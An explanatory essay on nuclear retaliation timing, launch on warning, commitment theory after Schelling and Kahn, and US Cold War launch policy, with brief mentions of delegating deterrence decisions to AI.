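# Launch on warning, the Soviet Perimeter system, and whether states would make AI systems deliberately hard to switch off

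## Nuclear retaliation and the points at which it can be stopped

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. It can work even if a state cannot block the attack, as long as the other side expects to lose more than it would gain by attacking. To expect that, the other side must believe that enough weapons will survive and that someone will fire them. Hardened silos, submarines and spare command posts support the first belief. The second is harder to establish, because a government that has already lost its cities gains little by destroying the attacker's.

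One proposed answer is for a state to give up its ability to hold back, so that retaliation no longer depends on what anyone wants at the time. Many writers have interpreted the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, a backup for sending launch orders after the leadership had died, as an example of this. Some now ask whether the same reasoning could lead states to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that they cannot easily switch off. Both cases concern the power to stand down, meaning the ability of a state's leaders or crews to stop a response that they have prepared, switched on or begun.

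### Second strike, decapitation and the clock

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an attack. The United States spreads its weapons across a "triad" of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos, ballistic missiles on submarines, and bombers. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study Congress requested, compares how each would fare in an attack. An enemy has no good way to find submarines on patrol. Bombers are easy targets at known bases, but they can leave if they have enough warning. The United States can't move the missiles in its silos, but it can see an attack on them coming and launch them before it arrives. Most of the pressure to decide within minutes therefore comes from the silos.

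Firing early can substitute for having a missile that would survive an attack. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a report for Congress, found five feasible ways to base a new American ICBM, the MX. Four were hiding it among thousands of shelters, doing the same with a defence against incoming warheads, putting it on small submarines, and dropping it from aircraft. The fifth was leaving it in a silo and launching it before Soviet warheads arrived.

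A state with perfectly safe submarines can still be short of time if its leaders are not safe, because weapons that survive an attack are of no use if nobody can order their launch. Decapitation is an attack that kills the leaders, or cuts the communications, needed to order retaliation. In the United States only the president can give the order. The law fixes a line of succession, and the armed forces keep airborne command posts and a hardened "thin line" of communications for use after an attack. Even so, Chambers and colleagues note that a president who thought the command system fragile, or did not expect to live through the next half hour, might feel pushed to order a strike while it was still possible.

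The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, puts the flight time of a land-based missile between Russia and the United States at under thirty minutes. American launch procedures take about two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles, which leaves at most twenty-eight and eighteen minutes respectively. In that time, crews at the warning centres have to identify the attack, commanders have to brief the president on it and on the options, and the president has to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports analysts' estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and choose. The Japan Times (2017) cites a similar estimate, at most ten minutes, from Bruce Blair, a former ICBM launch officer who became a leading critic of these arrangements.

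A missile fired from a submarine close to the coast can arrive sooner because it has less distance to cover. How much sooner depends on where the submarine is. The American Strategic Air Command ran the bombers and ICBMs. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the command's own history for 1968 suggested that firing on warning was the best military response to submarine missiles aimed at the ICBM fields.

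### Four moments at which a state can fire

A state that expects nuclear attack can fire before it, during it or after it, and planners divide that span into four timings.

The first stage is pre-emption, which means striking because the other side seems about to strike. It is not retaliation, although war plans have often included it alongside retaliation. The evidence at this stage is what planners call strategic warning, which is intelligence about preparations such as an adversary dispersing its nuclear forces. Leaders know very little, because nobody has fired and a dispersal may be an exercise or a precaution. If they wait, they lose the chance to destroy weapons on the ground. The first integrated American war plan, which President Eisenhower approved in 1960, included a pre-emptive option. President Kennedy was later briefed on an estimate of 30 million American deaths and injuries,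 and remarked that pre-emption was "not possible for us". The limited evidence available suggests that Soviet planners reached a similar conclusion, because American forces were too widely dispersed for a first strike to destroy them.

Launch on warning means firing on sensor reports of incoming missiles, before any warhead has exploded. Blair (2019) writes in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* that satellites detect a launch about one minute after it happens. Dvorkin (2015), drawing on his career as a Russian general, explains in *Stabilizing Decisions* that Russia's satellites could show where missiles had come from and roughly how many there were, but not where they were going. Leaders decide only after ground radars supply the trajectories. American procedure likewise requires agreement between two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and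 radar.

At this point leaders may know the size and direction of an attack, but only from instruments. The radars that the United States built in the early 1960s gave about fifteen minutes of warning. Around 1960, analysts working for the National Security Council, the president's security staff, thought this was hardly enough time to assess the warning, decide what to do and transmit an order. In 1961 Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, assured a senator that it was enough to do all three and also launch the alert bombers and many of the missiles.

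The Carnegie Endowment (2019) distinguishes four outcomes, depending on whether the attack is real and whether the president launches. Launching on a false alarm starts a nuclear war, whereas waiting it out loses nothing. If the attack is real, a president who waits loses the silo missiles but still has the submarines.

The next timing, launch under attack, has caused much confusion because the phrase has two meanings. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff gave it the same definition as launch on warning, a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. The corresponding Soviet term meant a launch ordered only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The Canadian Pugwash Group, a disarmament organisation, considered the existing terms so loose that it proposed a new one, "launch after detonation", for a policy of never firing on sensor data alone.

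Under the Soviet definition, leaders know that the attack is real because part of it has landed, but they do not yet know how much more is coming. With every minute they wait, they lose more silos and perhaps the command post. The missiles they want to fire may also have to climb through nuclear explosions. The Soviet Union had acquired some ability to launch in these conditions by the early 1980s, mainly by hardening missiles such as the SS-18 against nearby detonations.

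Ride-out, the last of the four, means absorbing the attack and retaliating with what survives. Surviving leaders can find out who attacked, what the attack destroyed and what they have left, and they can take hours or days to decide how to respond. Dvorkin reports that Pentagon officials have periodically stated a preference for ride-out for this reason, and Chambers and colleagues describe a policy, held through several administrations, of not relying on launch on warning. But a country that rides out an attack loses most of its silo force and depends heavily on surviving commanders. Submarines make the loss of the silos less serious but do not reduce the dependence on commanders, so a country can have an excellent second-strike force and still worry about decapitation.

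### Always and never

Designers of nuclear command systems must ensure that the weapons always fire when a proper order comes and never fire otherwise. Specialists usually call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control, but Chambers and colleagues use "positive control" to mean that weapons operate only when and as the president orders, which includes parts of both requirements.

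Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, defines command and control as the operational means by which a state plans the management, deployment and possible release of its weapons. Almost every choice in this planning favours one demand somewhat over the other. If a missile crew cannot fire without a code held in the capital, a rogue or panicked crew cannot launch, which is good for negative control. But if an attack destroys the capital, the code never arrives and the crew cannot retaliate. The state can avoid this through predelegation, which means giving the crew the code in advance, with authority to use it under stated conditions. Retaliation then no longer depends on the capital surviving, but the crew can start a war by mistake. In a later essay, Arceneaux argues that delegating early in a crisis endangers stability between the two sides.

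The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the "always/never dilemma". His colleague Scott Sagan went further and wrote that political leaders had asked the American military commands to do the impossible (quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). That may be too strong, because engineering can sometimes improve both sides of the dilemma, for instance through communications that survive an attack, so that the code arrives. But it cannot remove the conflict in the worst case, when the line is dead and the crew has to treat the silence either as a broken cable or as the end of the government.

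### Four stopping points

Locks and codes stop unauthorized launches, but they can't stop a launch ordered because of a false alarm, since the order itself is authentic. Stopping that kind of launch requires a person with the power to stand down. There are four points at which someone might use that power, and a state can keep some of them while losing others, so calling a system "unstoppable" means little without specifying the point.

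**Not switching the system on.** In a state that waits for warning, the leader can decline to give the launch order. Chambers and colleagues stress that American procedure does not make launching the default, even during a large attack, and that the president can always refuse or keep gathering information. In automated retaliation, a machine starts the launch once set conditions are met, with no further human decision. Leaders therefore make their choice when they arm the machine, perhaps during a crisis and days before any missile has flown. They can still refuse at that point, but they know much less than a leader responding to a warning would.

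**Cancelling a launch order.** The Carnegie Endowment notes that an American president can rescind a launch order. Based on NTI's figures for launch procedures, the president would have about two minutes to do so before ICBMs left their silos, and about twelve before submarines launched their missiles. Someone with the authority to cancel must also reach every crew that has received the order. This has a fair chance of working after a false alarm, because the leaders are alive and communications are intact. After a successful decapitation strike, there may be nobody left to cancel the order and no way to send the cancellation. A backup system that takes over when communications fail faces the same problem, because that failure may also cut off the people who could call it back.

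**Refusal by the crew.** Blair (2020) recounts in *Loose Cannons* that, one midnight during the Cold War, an emergency message from the Pentagon ordered him and his crewmate, in an underground launch centre in Montana, to prepare to fire dozens of Minuteman missiles. They opened the safe, took out the launch keys and the codes for authenticating an order, and strapped themselves into their chairs. Had a launch order followed, both officers would have had to act. According to Warrior Maven, a defence news site, two people in each centre take keys from separate lock-boxes and turn them together.

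Either officer can refuse, which makes this the clearest case of a human veto, a point at which a person can still refuse or cancel what a system recommends or has begun. This safeguard is weaker than it looks. Crews can use the codes to check whether an order is genuine, but not whether it is wise. They also train to comply, and Blair recalls practising launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974. A refusal in one launch centre does not by itself stop an order sent to all of them.

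**Recall or destruction after launch.** Bombers take hours to reach their targets and can be recalled by radio. The National Security Council analysts considered this an important advantage, and they doubted that American doctrine would allow anyone to fire "irrecallable" missiles solely on information from a warning system. Doctrine later allowed that option, but nobody can yet recall an ICBM or destroy it in flight by command, so a missile attack can be called off only before launch. One common explanation for leaving out a destruct signal is that an enemy might learn to send it.

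## How giving up a choice can make a threat believable

A government that has already lost its cities gains little by retaliating, so an attacker may decide in advance that the threat to retaliate is a bluff. The government might still fire out of revenge, or to destroy weapons the attacker has kept back, but it would risk another salvo in return.

The American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) analysed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Sometimes people threaten only what they would do anyway, as when a firm warns that it will match a rival's price cut. At other times they threaten something they would never want to do, such as ramming a car that fails to give way. A driver who threatens to ram gains only if the other driver believes him. He therefore has a reason to bind himself in advance, because he won't have to carry out the threat if it works.

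Binding oneself in this way is called commitment. It means removing or penalising one's own later options so that others change what they do. Schelling compared it to the "last clear chance" doctrine in accident law, under which courts consider which party could still have prevented a collision when the other no longer could. A commitment leaves that last chance with the opponent. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling quoted his early summary of the idea: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalled that it came to him in graduate school, from reading reviews of a founding book on game theory rather than the book itself.

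Schelling did not think a country had to give up a choice to make every threat believable. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), he treated a country's threat to fight for its own territory as believable almost without effort. Nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the United States would fire its missiles to defend France. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, draw a similar distinction from later research. Nuclear weapons appear to deter major nuclear attacks on a country's homeland, and scholars mainly dispute what else they can achieve. A system that retaliates for an attack on its owner's territory therefore backs a threat that is already quite believable.

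### Chicken and the discarded steering wheel

The usual example of commitment is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with driver A's first in each cell.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A does better to swerve if B is going to drive straight on, losing 1 instead of 10, and to go straight if B is going to swerve. With these numbers, A should go straight only if A thinks the chance of B swerving is above 90 per cent, so B can win by convincing A that the chance is zero.

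In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a driver makes his threat believable by speeding up until he can no longer stop. In a more famous version, usually credited to the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, he pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, explains that such a move typically turns a one-stage game into a two-stage one. The original game has two stable outcomes, one for each possible winner. Once one driver has visibly lost the ability to steer, the other can only respond to that.

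In a game of chicken, the drivers choose at the same time, each hoping to outlast the other. In a nuclear war, the victim decides whether to retaliate after the attacker has already acted. To make its threat believable, the victim would therefore have to act before the attack and give up its ability to stand down.

An automated launch system is one way to make a threat believable by giving up a choice. Schwartz and Horowitz, who tested the idea in survey experiments, argue that computers don't take the consequences of a nuclear war into account unless they are programmed to. Public threats and high alert levels also raise the risk of war, but they still leave a person to decide whether to launch.

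### Certain and probabilistic commitment

A driver without a steering wheel is certain to crash if the other driver keeps going. Schelling thought few people would believe a government had arranged certain disaster for itself over a limited aim, so he considered how it could use a risk of disaster instead. If one of two people in a boat says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other will not believe him. But if he rocks the boat so that it might tip over, the other has reason to worry.

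Schelling's purest example is a small black box that contains a roulette wheel and a device certain to provoke total war. The owner sets the wheel to spin once a day, tells the Russians the odds, and shows them that he cannot stop it until they have met his demands. He has to be willing to start the wheel but never has to decide on war, and his willingness is easier to believe if the odds of war are low. The risk must still be high enough that the Russians would rather comply than live with it. Schelling mentioned a one per cent risk for each week of defiance, which accumulates to a little under 10 per cent over ten weeks and about 41 per cent over a year.

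A retaliation machine is supposed to do nothing unless an attack comes, so its owner can in theory make the response certain without adding danger before an attack. Schelling's box, by contrast, endangers both sides from the first day. He therefore considered a small probability of disaster essential to the box, not just a weak substitute for a certain threat. Real machines fall between these cases because they can misread their sensors, which creates some risk every day.

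Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a risk of war that one does not completely control. He pictured the brink as a slope that grows steeper, where a person may slip despite trying not to. He was wary of the looser advice to "keep the enemy guessing", because if the response is still a choice, the enemy can guess that the side making the threat will prefer to hold back when the time comes.

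Probabilistic threats also do less harm when they rest on a misjudgement, such as overestimating an adversary's ability to stop its own allies or commanders in time. A state that has threatened certain war must then start one or lose its credibility, but a state that has threatened a one-in-twenty risk of war still has a 95% chance of avoiding it.

### What a commitment needs

A commitment works only if it is hard to reverse, the other side sees and believes it, and it comes before the other side has made its own commitment.

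The commitment has to be hard to reverse because both sides want a way out once a threat has failed. An opponent who can see a loophole beforehand will expect the threatener to use it. Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for judgement or discretion, and he found two military orders that came close to this. In 1949 Norway directed its officers to mobilise if the country came under armed attack, whether or not the government issued the order, and to assume that any order to stop was false. Switzerland declared in an order of April 1940, which every soldier carried in his service book, that it would fight and that any indication to the contrary was enemy propaganda.

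Schelling thought the main purpose of both was discipline and morale, but that they might also help deter an attack. They would also have stopped an invader who captured the government from using it to disarm the army. Leaders who issue such orders give up much of their ability to call off the response, although soldiers can still disobey.

A commitment can deter the other side only if they know about it, which is the point of a joke in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). In the film, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will go off automatically if nuclear weapons strike the country and that nobody can switch off, but it has not yet told anyone. A rogue American general sends his bombers to attack, one of them gets through, and the machine destroys life on Earth. The real Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret too, which makes it harder to see that system as a commitment.

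Schelling took a historical example from the Korean War. Chinese troops entered North Korea secretly in 1950 and surprised the United Nations forces. He suggested that an early, visible entry might have persuaded the UN command to stop where it was. Entering secretly brought great tactical advantages but could not deter an advance.

Even a public commitment may fail to convince. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American politician and diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". His colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" together. Schelling granted that this might intimidate somebody, but he did not want the United States to rely on a similar ritual, and he thought Khrushchev might not yet have had missiles that could reach Washington.

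Some French commentators proposed a firmer arrangement, a law that would put the French nuclear force beyond civilian control. A foreign government can read a law or count the soldiers in a garrison, but it cannot easily inspect a computer program. Lonergan (2025) writes in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that autonomy may make a threat more credible if a state can signal it effectively, but that opacity and incentives for secrecy make that signaling harder.

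The last condition is that the opponent must learn of the commitment before making one of his own. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post under a custom that makes a signed offer absolutely binding. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, there can be no sale. Two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment make the same mistake, with worse results. A threat cannot deter an opponent who is already committed when it reaches him, and only makes the disaster certain. An attacker must therefore learn of a retaliation machine before giving an irrevocable order.

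All of this assumes that the opponent's leaders control their own forces, a condition Schelling stated explicitly. The president in *Dr. Strangelove* never wanted the attack, so an announcement would have helped only if it had changed the general's mind.

### The deterrence threshold

How much certainty does a threat need? Suppose an attacker gains G if nobody punishes the attack and loses L if the victim retaliates. Let r be the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation, and let holding back be worth zero. The expected result of attacking is then

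(1 − r)G − rL.

This is negative, and the threat deters, when r is greater than G/(G + L).

If an attacker gains G = 20 when the other side doesn't retaliate and loses L = 80 when it does, the attacker expects to gain from attacking only if the probability of retaliation, r, is below 0.2. At r = 0.15 the expected result is 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 80 = 5, so it attacks. If a human crew controls the weapons and the attacker puts r at 0.6, the expected result is −40 and it doesn't attack. Replacing the crew with a machine that raises r to 0.99 lowers the expected result to −79, but in this model the machine adds nothing to deterrence because the attacker was already deterred at −40.

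Replacing the crews with a machine would add to deterrence if the attacker doubted them enough to put r, the chance of retaliation, below 0.2. But r can also be low for other reasons. If enough weapons survive, retaliation still requires that an order reach the crews and that they obey it. Suppose the attacker expects decapitation to leave a 15 per cent chance that the order arrives, and thinks the crews would almost certainly obey. Then r is about 0.15, and a machine that replaced the crews but still waited for the order would hardly change it. A backup link that raised the chance of delivery to 70 per cent would bring r to nearly 0.7 with the crews still in place. Removing the crews helps only when the attacker expects them to disobey. A state can fix the communication problem without giving up any choice.

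Uncertainty about r matters because the defender does not know what estimate the attacker will reach. An attacker who simply weighs expected gains and losses acts on an average estimate, so a wide spread around 0.6 makes no difference by itself. But if, as far as the defender knows, that average is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, there is a one in eight chance that it falls below 0.2 and the attack goes ahead. A machine that the attacker could see and understand might remove those low estimates.

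The estimate may also vary with the size of the attack. Schelling observed that an aggressor who proceeds "in moderate bites" can expect the victim to prefer not to strike back. A crew that would certainly fire if the capital were destroyed might hesitate after a single explosion at a remote base. A machine could remove that hesitation, but only if its owner were willing to start a full nuclear war over the remote base.

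Holding back can also be worth less than zero to the attacker, who in a crisis may expect the other side to strike first. If waiting is worth −50, the threshold rises to (20 + 50)/(20 + 80) = 0.7. A human crew at 0.6 then no longer deters the attack, but a machine at 0.99 still does. However, the machine can also make waiting look worse. Lonergan stresses that deterrence requires reassurance as well, because the adversary must believe it will escape punishment if it complies. Delegating decisions to AI agents can weaken that belief if the adversary thinks the delegation is hard to reverse, or is unsure whether it is. A rival who fears a launch on a false alarm has less to gain from restraint, so the threshold rises again.

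Giving up a choice can add the most credibility to threats that people would otherwise disbelieve. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research by Sechser and Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence, because offensive nuclear threats lack credibility. A state that wanted to seize territory under cover of a nuclear threat could therefore gain more from automation than one that only wanted to deter an attack on itself.

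### Kahn's doomsday machine

Kahn took the logic of certain retaliation to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which grew out of his work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He imagined a computer programmed to explode an entire stockpile of hydrogen bombs in response to a nuclear attack, covering the planet in fallout. Such a machine brings r close to 1 and makes L enormous. If G is 20 and L is 1,980, the threshold is only 0.01, so even a very doubtful threat would deter.

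Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine meets most of these criteria. It is terrifying, persuasion cannot stop it from firing, and it might cost less than the forces it replaced. Kahn even supposed that its builders could make accidents very unlikely. He rejected it because it was not controllable. If deterrence failed for any reason, no one could limit the killing, which would extend to neutral countries and to the population the machine was supposed to protect. He also considered that another nuclear state might set it off.

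Controllability can matter more than reliability. Suppose an ordinary deterrent fails once in a thousand years, on average, and each failure kills 100 million people. A doomsday machine that fails once in ten thousand years, but kills the three billion people alive in 1960, has an expected death toll three times as high. The threshold formula leaves out this toll because it describes the attacker's decision, not what happens to everyone else when the attacker decides badly.

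Kahn did not object in general to threats that involve risk. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, his later book *On Escalation* defined escalation as a "competition in risk-taking" and compared it to the game of chicken. Leaders in such a contest can still stop partway, but the doomsday machine would not allow that.

### Why states often keep their hands free

In *Untied Hands*, the political scientist Dan Reiter questions how far governments act on the theory. He argues that states often avoid binding themselves because doing so could force them to fight a war they would rather stay out of.

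Some of Schelling's own cases support him. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, the United States had only a vague commitment to the city as a whole, and it interpreted its obligations as not requiring force. Schelling thought a firm obligation to knock the wall down might have prevented it from going up. But that obligation might also have led to a battle with the Soviet army, and the American government accepted embarrassment instead.

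The Soviet government used a similar loophole the following year. In September 1962 it announced that an attack on Cuba would begin the unleashing of war. When President Kennedy imposed a naval quarantine on the island in October, the Soviet government accused the United States of piracy but avoided saying that the confrontation required a military response. Schelling interpreted this language as an attempt to undo an incomplete commitment.

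A commitment can also bind a state that never chose it. The Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island that would have been very hard to evacuate under fire. His ally, the United States, would probably have had to help them. Schelling thought the move was shrewd from Chiang's point of view but suspected that Washington might have preferred not to have the commitment.

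States bind themselves when they consider it worthwhile, but usually only in part. The 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin could not have defeated the Soviet army, but their deaths in an attack would have made it almost impossible for the United States to stay out of the war. The garrison committed the United States to some response while leaving the president free to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

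Schelling accepted the Pentagon's rough principle of keeping many options available, but he insisted that some options are an embarrassment because an opponent will expect a state to take the easy way out. Reiter's objection doesn't refute that reasoning, but it makes the drawbacks of following it more prominent. A state whose human crews already bring r to 0.6 would face those drawbacks and gain nothing by binding itself further, at least against the attacker in the example.

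The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from the pattern Reiter describes. If most nuclear states have kept their freedom to choose, they may have judged the theory wrong, or they may have felt secure enough not to need it. States that doubted they could retaliate at all after a first strike are a stricter test of the theory.

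## Launch on warning: what it gives up and what it keeps

The United States had little reason to doubt that it could retaliate at all, because its submarines were safe. But from the late 1960s its planners worried that a Soviet first strike might destroy the missiles in its silos. American officials left the launch decision with the president, although the theory of commitment suggests letting a machine fire the missiles. They tried to make every other step fast enough for the missiles to leave before Soviet warheads arrived.

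### From sensor report to launch

Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the warning procedure to their fellow senators in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, after two false alarms that June. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and analysts compared it with earlier readings from Soviet missiles. Ground radars then tracked the missiles. The reports went to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre and a reserve centre in Maryland.

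Officers at these posts assessed the reports in up to three conferences. Duty officers held the first, a "missile display conference", which ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat. If he thought a threat was possible, senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff joined a "threat assessment conference" and could take steps to protect the forces, such as preparing airborne command posts for take-off. Only the third, the "missile attack conference", included the president. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America and four threat assessment conferences. They had never held a missile attack conference.

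After that conference, the president would choose an option from the war plan or decline to, and the Pentagon would send any order to the crews. Hart and Goldwater emphasised that trained people evaluated the data at every step and that only they could direct a response. Some opponents described the posture as automatic. According to Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'*, an article in an activist magazine, it would leave the decision "entirely to machines", although the version most often considered would let the president say yes or no. Automated retaliation would remove that human veto.

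### How the half hour is spent

The Office of Technology Assessment drew up illustrative timelines for a surprise attack. The timelines are based on a future warning system with additional sensor aircraft and rocket-launched probes, so the system in service in 1981 might have performed worse. The table shows the timeline for a full attack on the American silos.

| Minutes after Soviet launch | Events |
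|---|---|
| 0 | Soviet crews launch several hundred ICBMs. Satellites report how many, of what type and from where. |
| 5 | Satellites narrow the targets to the central United States. Reserve command posts and sensor aircraft take off. |
| 10 | The president is in contact with the command posts. |
| 15 | Several sensors agree that over 2,000 warheads are heading for all the ICBM fields. |
| 20 | The president orders the launch of half the ICBM force, or all of it, or chooses another response. |
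| 20–30 | American missiles leave their silos. |
| 30 | Soviet warheads arrive. |

By minute 15, sensors can predict where the warheads will land, and 5 to 10 minutes remain for a decision, depending on how quickly crews can act. In 1975, analysts at RAND estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision, so an order at minute 20 would leave three minutes to spare. The aerospace company McDonnell Douglas had allowed 15 minutes for sending, decoding and carrying out the order, which would require the president to decide as soon as the predictions came in. Blair later told the National Security Archive that launching a Minuteman took three minutes at most.

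Missiles from nearby submarines could use up nearly all of this time. In the Office of Technology Assessment's scenario for an attack on Washington, the command posts notify the president at minute 5 and the warheads land at minute 10. In mid-1981, defense officials studied a case in which the attacks on command and communications systems came only 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile left the water. They found no combination of equipment and procedures fast enough to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order.

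In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive (2012), Robert Gates, a former director of the Central Intelligence Agency, wrote that President Carter would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. William Odom, an army officer on Carter's national security staff, joined a conference call about a radar report that turned out to be false. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) recalled wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". He wrote that he could have put the president on the line at once, but with "only the uncertain data on which no confident decision could have been made".

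### Deciding before the attack

A president who might die before deciding could decide earlier. The Office of Technology Assessment described several ways to arrange this. In one, the president hears at minute 5 that missiles are heading for Washington and authorises a launch that will go ahead only if the city is destroyed. An airborne command post confirms the explosions at minute 12 and carries out the president's choice at minute 15.

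In another arrangement, the president chooses the responses in peacetime, and the crew of the command aircraft carries them out unless the president intervenes. Engineers could have "wired" the responses into the missile force, leaving the crew with nothing to do. To guard against spies, the president might set only the probability of each response and change the probabilities from day to day. This is close to Schelling's idea of leaving something to chance, except that chance would play a part only after an attack had begun.

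Under standing instructions, the missiles would launch if nobody heard from the president, whereas under the normal procedure they would stay in their silos. The president would keep a veto, but a successful decapitation strike would leave nobody to use it. The Office of Technology Assessment presented these arrangements as possibilities for a system that nobody had built, and left political leaders to decide whether any of them was acceptable.

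### What the president loses by deciding early

Before any warhead lands, a president has only sensor data, which cannot show why the other side fired or whether it will fire again. The schedule also leaves no time for diplomacy between attack and response.

Waiting might leave a president worse informed in one respect. Even a small attack could disrupt communications so badly that the warning data would remain the most complete account of it for a long time. This argument is fair when applied to the size and direction of an attack, but weaker when applied to a possible false alarm, because commanders would soon know if nothing had exploded.

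The Office of Technology Assessment thought electronic systems tend to make random errors, which rarely look like a plausible attack and are even less likely to look like the same attack on two kinds of sensor. People are better at correcting errors but can also make "highly structured" ones. When someone loads a simulated attack into a warning computer, as happened in 1979, the computer receives a coherent picture and has little ability to detect that it is false. Adding sensors reduces random errors more than structured ones.

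The largest loss is the ability to reverse the order, because nobody can call missiles back after launch. Bombers gave the president that ability. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, explains that in 1958 President Eisenhower approved a system under which bombers could take off, fly to "failsafe" points near Soviet territory and orbit there until ordered to attack or return. In the early 1960s the first wave needed roughly six hours to reach the line where it had to stop. A commander could therefore send bombers on a doubtful warning and still call them back.

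Launch on warning leaves the president free to refuse to launch, but it can make refusing more dangerous. A state whose missiles can survive an attack loses little by waiting, while one that relies on early launch instead would lose most of its silo force if it waited out a real attack. The risk of that loss is a mild form of commitment. It also puts pressure on a president facing a false alarm, who can't yet know that waiting would do no harm.

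### From fifteen minutes of warning to thirty

The scientist Jerome Wiesner told Eisenhower in 1959 that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch could give American crews time to fire before their missiles were destroyed. In 1961 McNamara said the fifteen minutes of warning from radar was enough for this, but he seems to have disliked the idea. A witness remembered him growing furious when General Bernard Schriever used launch on warning to justify infrared satellites. McNamara replied that the United States would never do it while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 he refused to deploy the satellites because of their cost, their overlap with other systems and the protection hardened silos already gave.

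Meanwhile, missiles became faster to launch. Earlier liquid-fuelled missiles took up to fifteen minutes, but in October 1962 the secretary of the Air Force told Kennedy that the first twenty Minutemen, once on normal alert, could all launch in thirty seconds. By 1968, planners at the Strategic Air Command were considering the threat of a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarine missiles would explode above the silos to stop the Minutemen from launching. The planners favoured launching on warning in response but judged it "politically unacceptable", and hoped that objections would fade as warning systems improved.

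The satellites came into service in the early 1970s and increased the warning time for an ICBM attack to nearly thirty minutes. They were also supposed to be more reliable. According to a 1969 White House briefing paper, half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false, while the new satellite might give one false alarm a year. Even so, a defense panel concluded in 1970 that a president might not be sure of an attack without confirmed nuclear explosions. Blair recalled that the whole missile force was geared to launch on warning during his service.

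The Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American nuclear war plan, gained a launch-on-warning option on 1 October 1979 that used only Minuteman missiles. American officials called it "launch under attack". During the 1980s planners extended it to bombers and submarines.

### Saving missiles or keeping Moscow uncertain

A week after the option entered the plan, Odom urged Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to have it withdrawn. In his memorandum, *Launch From Under Attack* (White House, 1979), he called the warning system "just not good enough" and thought an enemy would probably disable it. He also objected to the targets, empty Soviet silos and some conventional forces, because striking them would achieve little beyond provoking a major Soviet response. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first strike could destroy many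 of the warheads in the second.

Odom's last worry was that the option would leak, since it would contradict the professed American policy of controlling escalation. Someone trying to make a commitment would have wanted the Soviet government to know about it. The National Security Archive doubts that the memorandum went further than Brzezinski.

Other officials wanted the option for different reasons, the simplest being to save the missiles. In a Carter-era paper, the Department of Defense called for it because land-based missiles would "become vulnerable in the early 1980s". Military planners also wanted ICBMs to reach "time urgent" targets, such as missile and bomber bases, before Soviet forces could leave them. That would be a reason to fire early even if one's own missiles were safe, although Odom's point about empty silos counts against it.

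Many civilians cared more about the effect on Soviet planners. Harold Brown, later Carter's secretary of defense, argued in 1970 that the ability to launch on warning would make an attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition, but he did not endorse launch on warning as a doctrine. At a National Security Council meeting in 1975, Henry Kissinger and Pentagon officials wanted Moscow to remain unsure whether the United States had such a policy. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, remarked that it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational". Paul Nitze, a veteran official usually considered a hawk, had already called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, though he accepted that vulnerable silos might force the country into it.

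The Air Force planned to launch a Minuteman from California in response to a satellite signal, to "add credibility" to official statements about the capability. The deputy secretary of defense, Robert Ellsworth, cancelled the test. RAND's analysts had recommended building the capability for its deterrent value but not announcing a policy, because they expected fierce opposition. Officials were thus willing to let Soviet planners infer that the capability existed but reluctant to commit to using it.

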